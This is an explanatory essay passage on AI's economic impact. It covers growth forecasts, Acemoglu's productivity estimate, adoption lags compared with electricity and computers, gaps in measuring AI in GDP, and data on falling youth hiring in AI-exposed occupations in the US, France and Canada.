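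Economists who emphasize bottlenecks reply that some work could need people for decades. Jones and Tonetti's examples include running a kindergarten, rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), the large gains arrive only after AI has taken over the vast majority of such weak links. Bayesian Investor objects in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) that Jones doesn't consider early enough dates for automation, and expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. That forecast is one writer's judgement, but the objection is fair, because a projection based on US history since 1950 can't capture a sudden change in pace.

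The labour share could eventually provide evidence on which side is right. In Jones and Tonetti's model, it rises towards 100% if some essential tasks always need people, because the tasks AI does become so cheap that nearly all spending goes on the rest. If AI can do everything, the labour share falls towards zero. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would greatly raise growth and lower the labour share, even without automated research. Wages could rise or fall, since workers would get a much smaller share of a much larger output.

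### Acemoglu's estimate

The best-known low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, who calculated in 2024 that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to total factor productivity over the next decade. He multiplied the share of work that firms can profitably give to AI by the saving on that work. For example, if AI handled tasks that made up 5% of the economy's costs and cut their cost by 15%, productivity would rise by 0.75% in total.

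The result depends almost entirely on the inputs. Aghion and Bunel changed some of them and got about 0.7 points a year, ten times as much. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), the 2025 version of Acemoglu's paper still finds modest gains. But Acemoglu's figure is low because he judged that most of the tasks AI could then help with were low in value or beyond what it could do reliably. That was reasonable before capable agents but is now out of date. If AI halved the cost of 20% of the economy's work over a decade, the same method would give about one point a year.

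### The lag behind electricity and computers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will take decades to transform the economy, because people, organizations and laws adapt far more slowly than models improve. The history of electricity and computers supports their argument. Thomas Edison's first power stations opened in 1882, but productivity in American factories did not surge until the 1920s, after owners had reorganized production around electric motors. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. US productivity growth picked up around 1995, more than two decades after the first microprocessors, and slowed again about ten years later.

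Cheap computing did not raise long-run growth. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the economist Charles Jones, who points out that a desktop computer is now about 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s. Yet the US economy has kept growing at about 2% a year.

The delay between adoption and economy-wide change will probably be shorter for AI than it was for electricity. Firms don't have to wait for a new power grid, and a provider can give all its customers a better model on the same day. AI can also do some of the integration work, whereas electric motors couldn't help redesign factories. New firms built around AI could take customers from slower ones, so the economy could change before every old firm reorganizes.

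Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that high-stakes uses need experience with real cases, which better models can't supply in advance. A new firm also needs licences, customers' trust and often physical equipment. The delay is therefore likely to be shortest in work that people already do entirely on a computer, and longer in hospitals or construction. ChatGPT came out only in November 2022, so its modest effect on the economy so far is about what either side would expect.

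### Productivity in 2026

Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford estimates that US productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4% over the past decade, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*. In the fourth quarter, output grew at a 3.7% rate, while revised figures lowered job growth by about 403,000. Brynjolfsson explains this with the productivity J-curve, in which firms first spend time and money on reorganizing and training, which lowers measured productivity, and see the gains later.

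The timing fits, but the evidence that AI was the cause is weak. One year's productivity figures are noisy, and spending on AI infrastructure could have raised output without making other firms more efficient. Brynjolfsson also co-founded an AI consulting firm.

Genre and Parpais (2026) of the Banque de France surveyed about 7,000 French firms with at least 20 employees between February and April 2026. Two-thirds used generative AI, and 31% of those said it had already raised their productivity. This is more encouraging than the international survey in which nine in ten executives reported no effect over the previous three years, though the French result doesn't show how large the gains were. The French firms expected bigger gains over the next three years but no significant fall in their selling prices. If they are right, the savings will at first go mostly to profits or wages rather than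 to customers.

#### What official statistics miss

Statisticians calculate real output by dividing spending by a price index, so an index that misses improvements in quality understates growth. Suppose customers spend $100 million on an AI service two years in a row, and in the second year the service is twice as good. Real output has doubled, but the statistics will show this only if the price index falls by half. US consumer price statistics for software compare the same products over time, so they miss most of the improvement that comes from new models.

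In Brookings' *Counting AI*, Christos Makridis and Brynjolfsson (2026) describe other measurement gaps. When a firm builds its own AI tools or prepares data for them, accountants usually record the cost as a running expense instead of an investment. This makes the firm look less productive at first and more productive later, which exaggerates the J-curve. Many AI services are free or come with existing software at no extra charge, and GDP does not include the time they save people at home. GDP also leaves out some of AI's downsides, such as new cybersecurity risks.

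Official statistics could substantially understate economic growth. *Where is AI in GDP statistics?* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates that quality-adjusted AI production in the United States grew more than 20-fold a year in 2024 and 2025. It puts the sector's value at about $250 billion in 2025, or roughly 0.8% of US GDP. If official statistics missed the entire fall in the price of AI, they would understate growth by about 0.8% of that fall. That would be about 0.4 percentage points a year using Zhu's quality-adjusted index, which falls by 0.51 log points a year, or about 2 points using Epoch AI's fall of 2.6 log points.

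Both figures are probably too high, because firms buy much of this AI as an input, and its benefit should appear in their own output. Mismeasurement could therefore hide a noticeable improvement in productivity but is unlikely to hide growth of 10% a year.

Makridis and Brynjolfsson suggest using benchmark scores to adjust software prices for quality. This would be hard, since the fall Zhu measured depended heavily on the choice of benchmarks.

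### Jobs in 2026

Employment figures offer a separate check because they don't depend on price indices. The most detailed are in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the US payroll company ADP. It follows the same group of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million employees, from January 2021 to June 2026, and ranks occupations by how many of their tasks language models could help with or do.

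| Group | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| All workers | +6% |
| Workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations | +4% |
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed fifths | −11% |
| Ages 22–25, three least exposed fifths | +10% |

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that employment of young workers in the occupations more exposed to AI is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with that of young workers in other occupations. For every 100 young workers in each group in 2022, there are now 89 in the more exposed occupations and 110 in the others. The gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and the losses are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks.

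The pattern remains when technology firms and computer occupations are excluded, and interest rates and remote work don't explain it. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the whole gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT was released. Karger and colleagues cite a Danish study that found a similar decline among young workers but no strong link between the decline and employers' adoption of AI.

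French data show a similar pattern. In *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the Banque de France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations that are more exposed to AI, meaning that AI can do or assist with more of their tasks. Actu Alt Plus' *L'IA va-t-elle supprimer des emplois ?* (2026) puts the fall at 28% in the most exposed occupations, and Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Total employment at firms that use AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms.

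The link between AI and falling youth hiring is weaker in Canada. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to a November 2026 report, and youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. A generally weak job market for young workers could therefore explain part of the decline in youth hiring elsewhere.

Even if AI caused all of the American and French declines, they don't look like a rapid transition yet. Such a transition should increase job turnover, but in France both hiring and departures have fallen. In the United States, the gap comes mainly from reduced hiring, not from more people losing or leaving their jobs. When firms shrink departments by not replacing people who leave, the change can go on for years with little effect on total employment.

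Firms differ in their expectations for employment. The French firms that Genre and Parpais surveyed expect AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years. In a euro-area survey that the Banque de France (2026) analysed in May, manufacturing and service firms that used AI more heavily tended to expect faster workforce growth.
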